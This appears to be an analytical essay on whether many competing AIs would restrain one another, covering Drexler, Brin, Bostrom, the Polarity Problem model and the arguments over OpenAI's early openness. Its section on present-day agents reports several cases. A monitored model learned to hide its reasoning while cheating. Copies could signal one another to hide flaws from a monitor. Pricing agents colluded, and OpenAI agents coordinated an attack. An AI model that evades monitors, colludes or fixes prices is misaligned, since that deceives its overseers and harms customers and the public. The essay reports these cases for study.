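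In a short passage headed "Balance of Power", Drexler rejected the idea that rivals would hold one another in check. During the Cold War, a country could fall several years behind in technology and still keep a rough military balance. With advanced AI or self-copying machines, he wrote, "a lag of a single day could be fatal". He also considered developing the technology jointly with the Soviet Union, which he thought was more practical than it sounded because engineers on both sides use the same mathematics and joint projects had proved at least as easy as arms control. But he warned that sharing might produce balance without stability, as when two gunmen have their weapons drawn and are equally powerful, but either can remove the threat from the other by shooting first.

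Drexler supports the claim that AIs could contain other AIs, but not that equally powerful AIs would contain one another, because his plan needs one side to have an overwhelming lead and choose to protect everybody. He relied on democratic checks and public scrutiny to keep that side honest.

One of Drexler's examples would suit a world of rivals better. He imagined an automatic system in orbit that fires only at massive flights of missiles, whichever side launched them. No general could give it daily orders, and nobody could use it to attack or to blockade space. Two equal powers might both accept such a system if each could inspect the design. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, returns to shields in *Defend Against Physical Threats*, under the subtitle "Multipolar Active Shields".

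### Rivals who expose one another

David Brin, a science fiction writer who trained as a physicist, more clearly advocates balance. The Foresight Institute's *Mind Children*, a blog post from about 2008, quotes him at length. Brin argues that everyone, leaders especially, is deluded about something, and that no method a mind applies to itself has ever cured this. But people can force one another to notice their mistakes. He calls this "reciprocal accountability" and thinks it is central to everything the Enlightenment invented. He would be most reassured about powerful AIs if he saw many different ones arguing vigorously, under civil rules, and holding each other to account. The post credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with an earlier version, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*.

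The writer Michael Anissimov objected that an AI might not care about an invitation to join society. He argued that humans want to belong because they evolved in groups over millions of years, and that an AI would lack this motive unless somebody carefully built it in. The post's author agreed, but replied that the advantages of belonging to a civilisation are so great that joining would be an AI's only rational choice, even if it felt no gratitude.

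This reply works only if no AI can take what it wants by force. An AI that could take over would weigh membership against owning everything, as in Yudkowsky's example of an AI that gets far more from conquest than from trade. Even if the AIs are equals, the argument gives them a reason to belong to a civilisation of AIs, which might not need to include people.

Brin has since been more specific about what accountability requires. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, he asks for a variety of designs and minds, competing fairly in a generally open environment. In July 2023, Brin proposed three kinds of incentive:

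- The most capable AIs should have reasons to become separate individuals, since they cannot be rivals if one company or government controls them all.
- An AI that exposes a rival's faults should receive a reward, such as memory or processing time.
- An AI that grows more capable and behaves well should be allowed to reproduce by splitting into smaller AIs, which keeps the competitors to a similar size.

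Competition authorities already use something like the second incentive. The first member of a price-fixing cartel who confesses can escape punishment, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. The reward has to be large, though, if the partners expect to deal with each other again. Suppose two AIs each gain 10 units a month by hiding one another's faults, and either could instead collect a single reward of 15 for reporting the other. If the arrangement has more than a one-in-three chance of lasting from each month to the next, staying silent is worth more than the reward. The person or institution that hands out the processing time must also have control of it that the AIs cannot take away.

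*Contemplating artificial intelligence* (Brin, 2026) suggests that AIs might even choose such a system for themselves. They would notice that the universe appears to be empty and conclude that most civilisations fall under a single controlling power and stagnate. To avoid this, they would create many kinds of AI to check one another. This is a weak reason for confidence, since the universe might instead look empty because life is rare or because civilisations with many rival powers tend to destroy themselves. In the second case, the AIs would draw the opposite lesson and avoid creating rivals.

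### Law, property and community

Hanson relied more on the law than on rivals exposing each other. He thought AIs would not want to weaken the law by robbing people. This restraint works only among AIs of comparable strength, and it protects only people who own something.

*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2018) suggests giving people tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space, in a single distribution carried out gradually, so that everyone would own something by the time human skills have lost their economic value. People without savings would then have a stake in the economy's growth. But a right to part of an asteroid is worth something only if the AIs that reach the asteroid respect it, so the proposal would make people richer under the law without helping to enforce that law.

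Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped start the open-source project OpenCog, came closer than the others to OpenAI's later position. In "Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness" (2012), he and Joel Pitt defended developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with a human's breadth of ability, in the open. One of their nine recommendations was to create "a mutually supportive community of AGIs". They seem to have hoped for AIs that would cooperate more than for rivals that would restrain one another.

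Goertzel did not rule out a central power. In another 2012 article, he discussed an "AI Nanny", which would be a singleton if it succeeded. This system, somewhat more intelligent than people, would watch the whole world and hold back dangerous technology, including more advanced AI, for a limited time.

### Bostrom's objections

In his openness paper, Bostrom considered the argument that having many AIs would make the control problem less dangerous. Different people in different countries would build similarly capable AIs for different purposes. If one AI escaped its controls, the others, presumably still under human control, would constrain it. He found this "quite problematic" as an argument for openness, even apart from the general dangers of a multipolar world.

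He first pointed out that having many AIs does not ensure that any of them act in people's interests. Many modern humans competed with one another when our species shared the planet with Neanderthals and other hominids, but that did little for the other species, all of which died out. The comparison is a fair answer to anyone who relies on numbers alone. But developers have at least some influence over their AIs' goals, whereas Neanderthals did not design modern humans or choose what they would care about.

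The AIs might also share a flaw, especially if they are copies or slight modifications of one design. Ordinary software already has this problem. In 2014, researchers disclosed a bug called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, a free program that websites use to encrypt their traffic. The bug had been there for two years and left about half a million websites vulnerable, including those of competing companies, which could not serve as backups for one another because they all used the same code. But outsiders found the bug partly because anyone could read the code.

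Openness may produce more AIs but less varied ones. If the best code is free, more groups can build a capable AI, and fewer have a reason to invent their own design. Bostrom concluded that it was unclear how openness would affect the chance of a truly diverse set of AIs. He added that if having many AIs did help, it might be better for them all to be created by a single developer, who could make sure they were equally capable. But AIs from one developer would probably be even more alike than AIs from several developers using the same open code.

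Systems can also fail together when none of them is faulty. Bostrom's example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. An investment firm had set a program to sell $4.1 billion of stock-market futures at a rate based on the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell even faster. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9% before recovering most of the loss within the hour. Futures prices began to recover after the exchange's own system paused trading for five seconds. The exchange had the authority to halt every program in its market, but there might be no comparable authority over AIs acting all over the world.

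More capable AIs could cooperate in ways that people cannot. Bostrom cites work by Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues (2014) on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. In their version, the players are programs that can read each other's code. One such program cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two programs of this kind play each other, a theorem in logic implies that both find the proof and cooperate. Against a program that always betrays, it finds no such proof, so it betrays too and cannot be exploited. People have no source code to show, so AIs might be able to make reliable agreements with each other that they could not make with us.

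Finally, a balance might not last, since one AI or coalition could make a decisive breakthrough. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), Millidge thinks several AIs would probably share power stably, because greater intelligence brings diminishing returns, physical limits slow the growth of hardware, and competitors are closely matched. But these are all reasons to expect AIs to remain equal to each other, and Bostrom's objection about the hominids would still apply if they did.

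### Companies under a state, or small states among great powers

Bostrom also explained that the argument must assume that AIs with different goals would check one another, even if they shared a design. A single developer would have little reason to build AIs with different goals, since an AI that pursues someone else's aims is not working entirely for its owner, but several developers would naturally give their AIs different goals. Openness would then create a kind of safety that no developer would provide alone.

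In a multipolar world, no AI would be strong enough to seize control, alone or with allies. AIs would compete for customers and investors by offering good deals, as companies do now. But companies operate under a state that can punish them. Bostrom questioned how long the balance would last, and how people would fare, without a state powerful enough to regulate the AIs.

His less attractive comparison is 17th-century Europe. The AIs would be the strong states, and human populations would be small principalities hoping to find safety by joining the winning coalition.

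The later history of Europe gives some support to both hope and fear. After 1648, about 300 small territories survived inside the Holy Roman Empire for roughly 150 years, partly because the great powers did not want one another to absorb them. Most disappeared during the Napoleonic wars, and the German Confederation of 1815 had 39 members. Poland did worse, though it was much larger than any of the small territories. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided it among themselves in three stages between 1772 and 1795, which helped them maintain the balance of power with each other. A weak party that owns something valuable can lose everything without any strong party gaining an advantage over the others.

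The comparison with companies also has a problem, because a state would need similar power to enforce laws against superintelligent AIs, presumably from AIs of its own. Somebody would still have to solve the control problem for the state's AIs, so that they did what the state intended. If one such state governed the whole world, it would be a singleton. If there were several, people would depend on each state to control its AIs and on all of them to stay at peace.

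### The Polarity Problem

In a 2023 draft called "The Polarity Problem", the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein argue that several superintelligences would probably be safer than one. In their example, each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome, whereas if many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. Even if most AIs do not share their values, people might also have influence as members of a coalition, as small countries do.

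If each AI has a 10% chance of being friendly and all AIs control equal shares of the world, the expected share held by friendly AIs is 10% whether there is one AI or many. Having many AIs replaces a 10% chance of controlling everything with a fairly reliable small share, which could still be enormous by present standards. This argument assumes that friendly AIs can keep their share and that each AI's chance of being friendly is independent of the others'. Among 20 independent AIs, the chance that at least one is friendly is 88%, but it could be close to 10% if they all come from the same training method.

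Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge the danger of long wars between AIs that could kill human bystanders. They think the case for having several AIs depends on such wars being rare.

Most of the paper is about whether several AIs would survive at all. The authors assume that the first powerful AI will want to disable its rivals, and that later AIs will try to protect themselves. Three lengths of time decide the outcome in their simplest model: the lag between the first AI and the second, the time the first needs to prepare an attack, and the time the second needs to prepare a defence. The first AI wins if

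attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose the second AI is 15 days behind the first, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3. The second AI's defence is ready on day 18, before the attack, and both survive. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes 6, the first AI wins easily. With some uncertainty allowed for in these figures, the chance of a single winner was about 0.3% in the first case and almost 100% in the second.

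In this model, openness can decide the outcome by shortening the lag. With a lag of 93 days, like that of the best open model in December 2026, the first AI would win with any attack it could prepare in three months. If publication cut the lag to 14 days, an attack that took 30 days would fail against a defence that took 10. But if an attack takes less time than a defence, the first AI wins even with no lag. The authors think this quite likely, because cyberattacks tend to be easier than defence when neither side has invested much. In one of their examples, where the lag is months and attacks and defences take days, the chance of a single winner is at least 92%. They think several AIs would be safer, but their model gives little reason to expect several unless somebody works to bring that about.

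They also conclude that the length of takeoff doesn't matter, since it delays both AIs equally. This is true only if takeoff doesn't affect the other three times. Suppose a fast takeoff produces AIs that plan ten times as quickly, so that the attack in the first example takes 3 days and the defence takes 0.3. If the lag is still 15 days, the first AI now wins. If the lag also shrinks tenfold, to 1.5 days, both survive as before. As in Kokotajlo's correction, speed helps the leader if its lead in time does not shrink.

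### Why an AI might decide not to attack

In later versions of the model, each AI weighs the possible results before acting. Suppose an AI values victory at 100, continued peace at 60 and a failed attack at 50. Attacking is its best choice if its chance of success is above 20%. If its rivals would punish a failed attack severely enough to reduce that value from 50 to 0, the chance would have to be above 60%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend making failed attacks worse for the attacker. They also suggest building AIs that value each additional unit of resources less than the one before, which makes victory less attractive.

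More rivals also help. If an AI has a 90% chance of defeating each rival, and the chances are independent, it has only a 35% chance of defeating all ten. Under the severe punishment, it would attack one rival but not ten. However, if all ten run the same software, a single weakness could give access to all of them, and the chance of defeating them all might still be close to 90%. The extra AIs that openness produced would then do almost nothing to deter an attack.

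An AI is also less likely to attack if it does not know whether it is ahead, because a rival might already be preparing an attack, which makes building a defence more valuable. The paper recommends making AIs less certain about their opponents' capabilities, which conflicts with openness about capabilities. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had similarly found that teams in a race can be safer when they know less about each other.

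Political scientists usually expect better information to prevent wars, because two sides that know which of them would win can settle and avoid the damage of fighting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assumed that AIs could not settle. If one AI gave up some of its computers to keep the peace, the other could take them and attack anyway. AIs that could prove what they would do by showing their code, as in LaVictoire's work, might avoid this problem.

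Agreements between AIs and people could be harder to reach. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that the two usual obstacles to a settlement are especially likely in this case. The first is poor information, since people have trouble measuring what an AI can do and understanding how it works, and the two sides may interpret the same information differently. The second is that either side may be unable to commit to a deal. If AIs can make peace with each other more easily than with us, a stable balance among them may not include people.

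The paper also warns against building more AIs just to create a balance. Each additional project makes it harder for humanity to decide not to build power-seeking AIs, and harder to find and disable dangerous ones. Greater variety also makes safety harder to achieve, because a method that makes one kind of AI safe may not work on another.

### How AI agents have behaved so far

Researchers have begun to test whether present-day AIs check one another or cooperate against the people using them. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had an older model, GPT-4o, watch a more capable one for cheating on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught 95% of the cheating they examined when it could read the other model's written reasoning, but only 60% when it saw only the model's actions. A weaker AI can catch a stronger one, so AIs might not have to be equal to check one another. But when the researchers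 trained the stronger model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

A model is less trustworthy when it checks the work of its own copy. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues considered a model that hides a flaw in a program and marks it with a signal that only its copies would recognise. A copy checking the program could see the signal and not report the flaw. People can test the copy by planting flawed programs and seeing whether it reports them, or they can have a weaker, trusted model rewrite the code to remove any signal. These precautions require people who control both AIs, as a single company does, and nobody would control both if they belonged to rival powers.

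AIs can also cooperate at customers' expense without communicating. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) had AI agents set prices for competing companies. The agents saw past prices and sales, were told to maximise long-run profit, and had no way to communicate. They soon charged more than competitive prices, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much more. In 2026 Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had recruited its competitors into an explicit price-fixing agreement in a simulation where AI agents run competing vending machines.

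These results cast some doubt on the hope that AIs would compete for human favour by offering good deals. They do not show that the agents were plotting against people, since the researchers had asked them to make a profit, and human sellers also fix prices when they can. But a coalition against people could begin the same way, with each AI pursuing its assigned goal and finding the others more useful as partners than as rivals.

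Models from different companies also share more flaws than one might expect. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. If one AI misses a problem, a rival may well miss it too, although wrong answers on a test are not the same as dangerous goals.

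Models with a common origin can share preferences as well as mistakes. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also preferred owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The preference generally transferred only when both models had started from the same base model. Using different base models could therefore block at least one hidden way for AIs to influence each other. This is some evidence for Brin's advice to build different kinds of AI, and for Bostrom's concern about everyone using the same code.

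In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated and cooperated in an attack on another company. This is strong evidence that running many agents does not by itself create a balance of power. Agents from one developer have much the same training, so a motive that leads one to join an attack is likely to affect many others. They can also predict each other well, which makes cooperation easier.

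The case is much weaker evidence of what rival companies' systems would do. Those systems would have different training and owners, and each owner might gain by exposing a competitor's AI. The similar mistakes that Kim and colleagues found are a reason not to count on these differences, but they do not show that rivals would join forces. A better test would give agents from several companies the same opportunity to cooperate in an attack, and offer a reward to any agent that reported the others.

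## What the 2015–2016 case for openness assumed

In December 2015, OpenAI's founders had no experiments on rival AIs to guide them. Musk and Altman explained their thinking to the technology journalist Steven Levy in an interview that Slate Star Codex quotes at length. Musk said that some people wanted many AIs and others a small number, and added, "We think probably many is good." He also liked the idea of tying AI to individual human will. Altman wanted AI to be freely available to everyone, and contrasted this with "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human".

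Levy asked whether this would also empower Dr. Evil, the villain of the Austin Powers films. Musk said they had debated that quite a bit. Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and he thought many AIs would do the same. He said that if there were only one AI, and Dr. Evil got hold of it or it went "off the rails", nothing could counteract it. He was therefore relying on there being many AIs to protect people from both malicious owners and AIs that nobody controlled.

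### What the founders had read and feared

Both men knew Bostrom's work. Musk had recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In early 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and that Bostrom's book was the best thing he had seen on the subject. He wrote that a machine might kill people without hating them, simply to take resources they were using. He thought progress might look slow and then suddenly become very fast, or be so gradual that people hardly noticed.

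At that time Altman wanted regulation under which governments would look for groups building such machines and might make them work on computers with no network connection. The law would require the first superhuman machine to do no harm, to detect other projects, and otherwise to leave the world alone. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to build a machine that would follow these rules. He also wrote that what happened with the first one seemed very important, which is hard to reconcile with relying on many machines.

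*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects Altman's emails to Musk. In May 2015 Altman wrote that people almost certainly could not stop AI from being developed, so it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". In June he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for individual empowerment, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". He proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it was not obvious how to do that, five people would decide, and he suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz.

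This was a plan to win the race to general AI and then share the result, which is different from publishing so much that nobody can win. If the first general AI had brought a decisive strategic advantage, five people would have held that advantage until they chose to give it away. That would have been small-group capture, at least for a while, however good their intentions.

The founders did not intend to release everything either. Altman expected continuing discussions about which work to open-source. In November he planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. The words "as is possible safely" in the original announcement therefore reflected a real reservation.

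Musk mainly feared DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. In February 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later he said he and the others had created OpenAI to make sure that no one company or person controlled AI.

### The argument in five premises

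Neither Musk nor Altman set out a complete argument. Their conclusion would follow from these premises:

1. No AI project gets so far ahead during takeoff that the others cannot restrain it.
2. AIs do what the people who hold them want.
3. Most of those people mean well, and together they can stop the rest.
4. Publishing research puts AIs of comparable strength in many hands.
5. Without publication, one company would probably control the most powerful AI.

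Hanson had argued since 2008 that discoveries leak and that no AI project would get far ahead, so the premise of rough parity had serious support. But the founders did not use his arguments in the Levy interview, and Altman had recently written that progress might be sudden, which would make parity less likely.

The assumption that AIs obey their holders had much less support. Bostrom's book is largely about how hard this would be to achieve. Alexander said that if a Dr. Evil really could use a superintelligence, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because somebody would have solved the control problem. His remark is slightly unfair to Altman, who did mention an AI going wrong. Altman's argument could still hold if control of some AIs failed, provided that most stayed obedient and could stop the others. But it would fail if they all shared a flaw, and he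 did not say why their flaws should be independent.

Altman supported the premise about well-meaning people with a comparison to human society. Most people are harmless, but their numbers help only if stopping an attack doesn't take too much more effort than making one. Suppose one AI owner in 1,000 is malicious and all the AIs are equally strong. The other 999 owners can easily stop an attack if doing so takes ten times as much effort as making it, but if it takes 10,000 times as much, they fail even if they all work together. An attack with Bostrom's engineered microorganism might be this hard to stop.

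The case for openness also assumed that publication would spread capability evenly, which was doubtful. Altman told Levy that anyone could repurpose OpenAI's work without sharing the result. Google could therefore use everything OpenAI published and keep its own discoveries secret. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, reported to Musk that DeepMind had directly used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated figures to run an obstacle course. DeepMind was the laboratory Musk feared most, and it was one of the first to gain from OpenAI's openness, though it published its results too, so the benefit was not entirely one-sided.

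In 2015, Google was the obvious candidate for sole control of AI, but Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu also had strong laboratories. Regulation, which Altman himself had proposed, was another alternative to both openness and a Google monopoly.

Expecting parity is also in tension with fearing a monopoly. If secrecy could give one company control of the world, a lead in AI must be extremely valuable, but it can't be that valuable if many AIs can restrain any one of them. Both can be true on Yudkowsky's steep landscape, where competitors stay level only if they share. The founders' argument depended on AI being like this, and they gave no reason to think it was.

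### Alexander's two questions

Alexander's Slate Star Codex post "Should AI Be Open?" replaced Dr. Evil with two other characters. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and will test for as long as necessary. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first, and is faster because he skips the testing. Dr. Good can therefore win only by starting well ahead, with most of the best researchers on his team. If he publishes the basic principles while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download them, add a supercomputer and switch the AI on. Openness therefore lets the most careless person in the world determine how soon AI is switched on.

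How much this matters depends on how fast takeoff is and how hard AI is to control. Alexander's argument fits into a table:

| | Control is easy | Control is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | Many people direct AIs of similar strength. Openness keeps any one owner from gaining too much power. | Developers have time to find faults, but openness lets careless ones release AIs that still have them. |
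| **Fast takeoff** | The first owner may become unstoppable. Openness gives Dr. Evil a chance to be that owner. | The first AI escapes control. Openness makes it more likely that Dr. Amoral built it. |

Openness makes sense as a safety policy only if takeoff is slow and control is easy. Alexander wrote that if takeoff is fast or control is hard, publishing is like sending every household instructions for a nuclear bomb that could destroy a hemisphere if its builder made a mistake.

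He gave several reasons to expect a fast takeoff. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. He put cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99, *Homo erectus* at 99.9 and modern humans at 100 on a scale of how much evolutionary work each brain required. He suspected that once researchers understood the principles behind a cow's intelligence, they could reach human level by simulating more neurons, and superintelligence by multiplying that number by ten.

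Alexander invented the scale himself, and it makes the last step look tiny because it measures evolutionary work instead of ability. But researchers have since tried something close to his proposal. OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, which are a little like the connections between neurons, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. Adding two zeros made the model much better and more general, as Alexander might have predicted, but GPT-3 still did most jobs far worse than a person. Each further zero also needed more chips and money, which gave competitors time to catch up.

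Alexander said little about a slow takeoff in which AI remains hard to control, because he expected people to adjust slowly improving AIs until they cooperated. Developments up to late 2026 have looked most like this case. Progress has taken years and the leading companies have stayed close together, yet their AI systems have sometimes taken serious actions that nobody intended, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents that METR investigated.

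Outsiders who can examine a model may find faults that its developer missed, and in a slow takeoff people have time to act on what they find. But openness can also make faults harder to correct. Alexander pointed out that when Google Maps directs drivers off a cliff, Google quietly corrects the program. A developer cannot correct copies of a model that other people have downloaded unless those people agree to replace them.

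### The fears Alexander called minor

Alexander could not work out which future the founders were trying to prevent. He considered several and thought none was bad enough to justify a greater risk of extinction.

One was that a single company might dominate software that everybody needed. He wrote that Microsoft had done this with Windows, and that Apple and Google still overtook it. Another was that AI would make the rich richer. He joked about the horror of a world in which "rich people had nicer things than the rest of us", and thought this a strange worry about software, which anyone can copy almost for free.

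The comparison with Windows works only while AI is an ordinary product. Another copy of Windows costs almost nothing to make, but a powerful AI needs chips and electricity for as long as it runs. If AIs did most of the world's work, someone with a thousand times as much computing power could have a thousand times as many workers, researchers or guards. That is a bigger advantage than having the premium version of a program.

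Alexander expected the government to stop any company that grew too powerful. He thought officials would break up a monopoly, as they had threatened to do with Microsoft, and regulate anyone who used AI to exploit people. They would probably act once someone had a quarter of the government's power. A company could overtake the government only if its AI improved too quickly for officials to respond, and he argued that OpenAI's policy would fail anyway in such a fast takeoff.

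This doesn't seem to follow, because takeoff could be too fast for a government to respond to and still slow enough for several AI projects to keep up with one another. A company with a quarter of the government's power would equal it in two years if the company's power doubled every year. The United States sued Microsoft in 1998 and won a break-up order in 2000, but an appeals court overturned the order in 2001 and the two sides settled later that year. The government's case over Google's search monopoly took almost five years to reach a decision on remedies, and the judge then refused to make Google sell its browser. A government could act much faster in an emergency, but only if its leaders recognised the danger and wanted to stop it.

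Governments might not want to intervene. A government could be the company's main customer, or its leaders could use the AI to stay in power. Alexander treated the state as an outside referee, but if it can side with the company, the founders' fear of concentrated power is much more serious.

Alexander had a better answer to this fear: even rule by Google would be far less bad than extinction. He thought it might not be terrible at all if the ruler had a superintelligent adviser and everyone had plenty. But a bad regime with such an AI might last indefinitely, so whether openness is worthwhile depends on how much it changes the probability of each outcome. Suppose openness lowers the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 10% to 5% and raises the chance of extinction from 10% to 12%. Openness is then worthwhile only if extinction is less than two and a half times as bad as permanent dictatorship.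 Neither Alexander nor the founders offered figures like these. He was right that the founders owed the public a stronger case, since they proposed to change how people developed a dangerous technology.

### Sutskever's answer

Alexander's essay reached OpenAI through Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. According to Internal Tech Emails (2026), Hassabis wrote to Musk on 2 January 2016 that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might make the world more dangerous. He linked to the essay and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues.

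Sutskever replied the same day and did not dispute the objection. He wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is more difficult to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything helps an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build unsafe AI. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, it would "make sense to start being less open". The "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" in agreement.

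This changed the argument as well as the timetable. The founders had told Levy that many people's AIs would restrain a bad actor. But people can receive the benefits of an AI without having one that could restrain anybody. A company could use an AI that it alone controlled to give everyone free medical advice and a monthly payment. OpenAI (2024) cited the free version of its AI, which has hundreds of millions of users, as an example of broad access. But those users reach it through OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI can change it or switch it off.

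The plan also works best in a slow takeoff, where it matters least, because a laboratory would have years to notice AI approaching and become more secretive. In a hard takeoff, the last safe moment to stop publishing might come when the best AI was still no smarter than a cow, and few people would see any reason to stop. By then Dr. Amoral would already have most of the ideas he needed.

Greg Brockman, another founder, said some of this outside the company. In March 2016, a *Wired* fact-checker asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. According to *OpenAI Email Archives*, he wrote in a draft reply that this was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. He repeated that many agents of similar capability could keep a bad actor in check, and said he did not claim to have all the answers. This was more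 cautious than what Altman had told Levy, but Brockman did not explain how there could still be many similarly capable agents if OpenAI stopped sharing.

OpenAI did become less open. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the details of the model's design and training, and Sutskever told The Verge that its earlier policy of sharing had been wrong. Musk later sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the founders' shared vision. OpenAI published Sutskever's email and Musk's reply, "Yup", in its defence. KTVU's *Live updates* report that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI in 2026 and that the judge dismissed Musk's claims.

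Once OpenAI planned to keep its most powerful AI to itself, it mattered much more who controlled OpenAI. This became an issue in 2017, when the founders discussed turning it into a for-profit company. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever had started OpenAI partly to prevent one person from controlling AI. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes them telling Musk it was a bad idea to create a structure in which "you could become a dictator if you chose to".

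### Hibbard's defence of transparency

Sutskever did not say whether he expected a hard takeoff. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued that one was unlikely. *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) was his reply to Alexander, in support of a petition for openness about what AI is used for and how it works.

He expected the first human-level AI to need so much computing power that only a few institutions could afford it. The institution that won the race would already be using its computers fairly efficiently, so it would have no large reserve of unused hardware and no simple way to make the program vastly more efficient. Neither the AI's computing power nor its efficiency could therefore increase explosively. An AI would also need knowledge, and it could gain much of that only by interacting with the world,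 which takes time.

Hibbard's other argument was based on mammal brains. Across mammals whose brains differ ten-thousandfold in volume, a signal crosses about 2.6 connections to get from one neuron to another. This number stays constant only if each neuron in a larger brain has more connections. In a simple random network, N neurons with k connections each are about log N ÷ log k steps apart. If that distance stays at 2.6, a brain with ten times as many neurons needs about 2.4 times as many connections per neuron, or 24 times as many in total. This makes growth more expensive, but a well-funded project could still afford it. An AI also doesn't have to copy the wiring of a mammal's brain.

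Hibbard thought that even a slow takeoff would lead to a world shaped by a few large AIs, whereas the founders expected it to produce many equal ones. He expected the first AIs to earn money, which would buy more intelligence, which would earn more money, so latecomers would fall further behind. He wanted openness so that the public could supervise the large AIs and their owners.

Hibbard feared manipulation most. Many internet services are free because other people pay to influence the users. A future AI could slip persuasion into ordinary conversation, or create subtle peer pressure, until it controlled society. Alexander had trusted the government to regulate anyone who exploited people with AI. Hibbard replied that AI was so complicated that companies could easily get regulators to serve the industry, and that an informed public would make this harder. He also asked how anyone could know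 that Dr. Good was good if Dr. Good's work was secret.

Hibbard's example was Volkswagen, whose cars contained secret software that reduced their emissions during official tests. The example supports outside inspection more than open source, because researchers exposed the cheating by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road, without needing to see the code. Reading the code may help even less with a modern AI, whose behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers that nobody fully understands. Outsiders would need to test the AI and find out how its owner was using it.

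Hibbard admitted that openness would also help a Dr. Amoral, but he thought governments could find secret projects by their use of resources and their dealings with the world. This is plausible for a giant data centre, which is visible from space, but less so for someone who downloads a finished model and alters it on a few rented machines, since altering a model takes far less computing power than building one.

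OpenAI's founders soon came to agree with part of his view. In February 2016 Sutskever thought that AI lacked key ideas more than it lacked large computer clusters. By June 2017 he was telling Musk that a competitive laboratory needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. A month later he estimated that Google's Brain team had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips researchers use to train AI. OpenAI had 600, and he now wanted it to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage".

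Publishing papers could not offset an advantage of that kind. OpenAI's founders had hoped to keep any one organisation from getting far ahead, but within two years they were looking for ways to gain a large lead themselves. Hibbard was probably too pessimistic about latecomers, though, since in 2026 Chinese developers with much less computing power were only a few months behind the American leaders.

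### The Riemann hypothesis

In Alexander's example of a hard takeoff, an AI goes from a cow's intelligence to building a ring around the sun in a month, and also proves the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI model, Claude.

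He released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the reasoning.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a timeline for Alpöge from 6 October to 16 November, which is 41 days, not much longer than Alexander's month. But Claude was already far more capable than a cow at the start. Anthropic reported that Claude had failed in an earlier attempt on the hypothesis but had accidentally found a new related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said at the time that the hypothesis was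 no closer to being solved.

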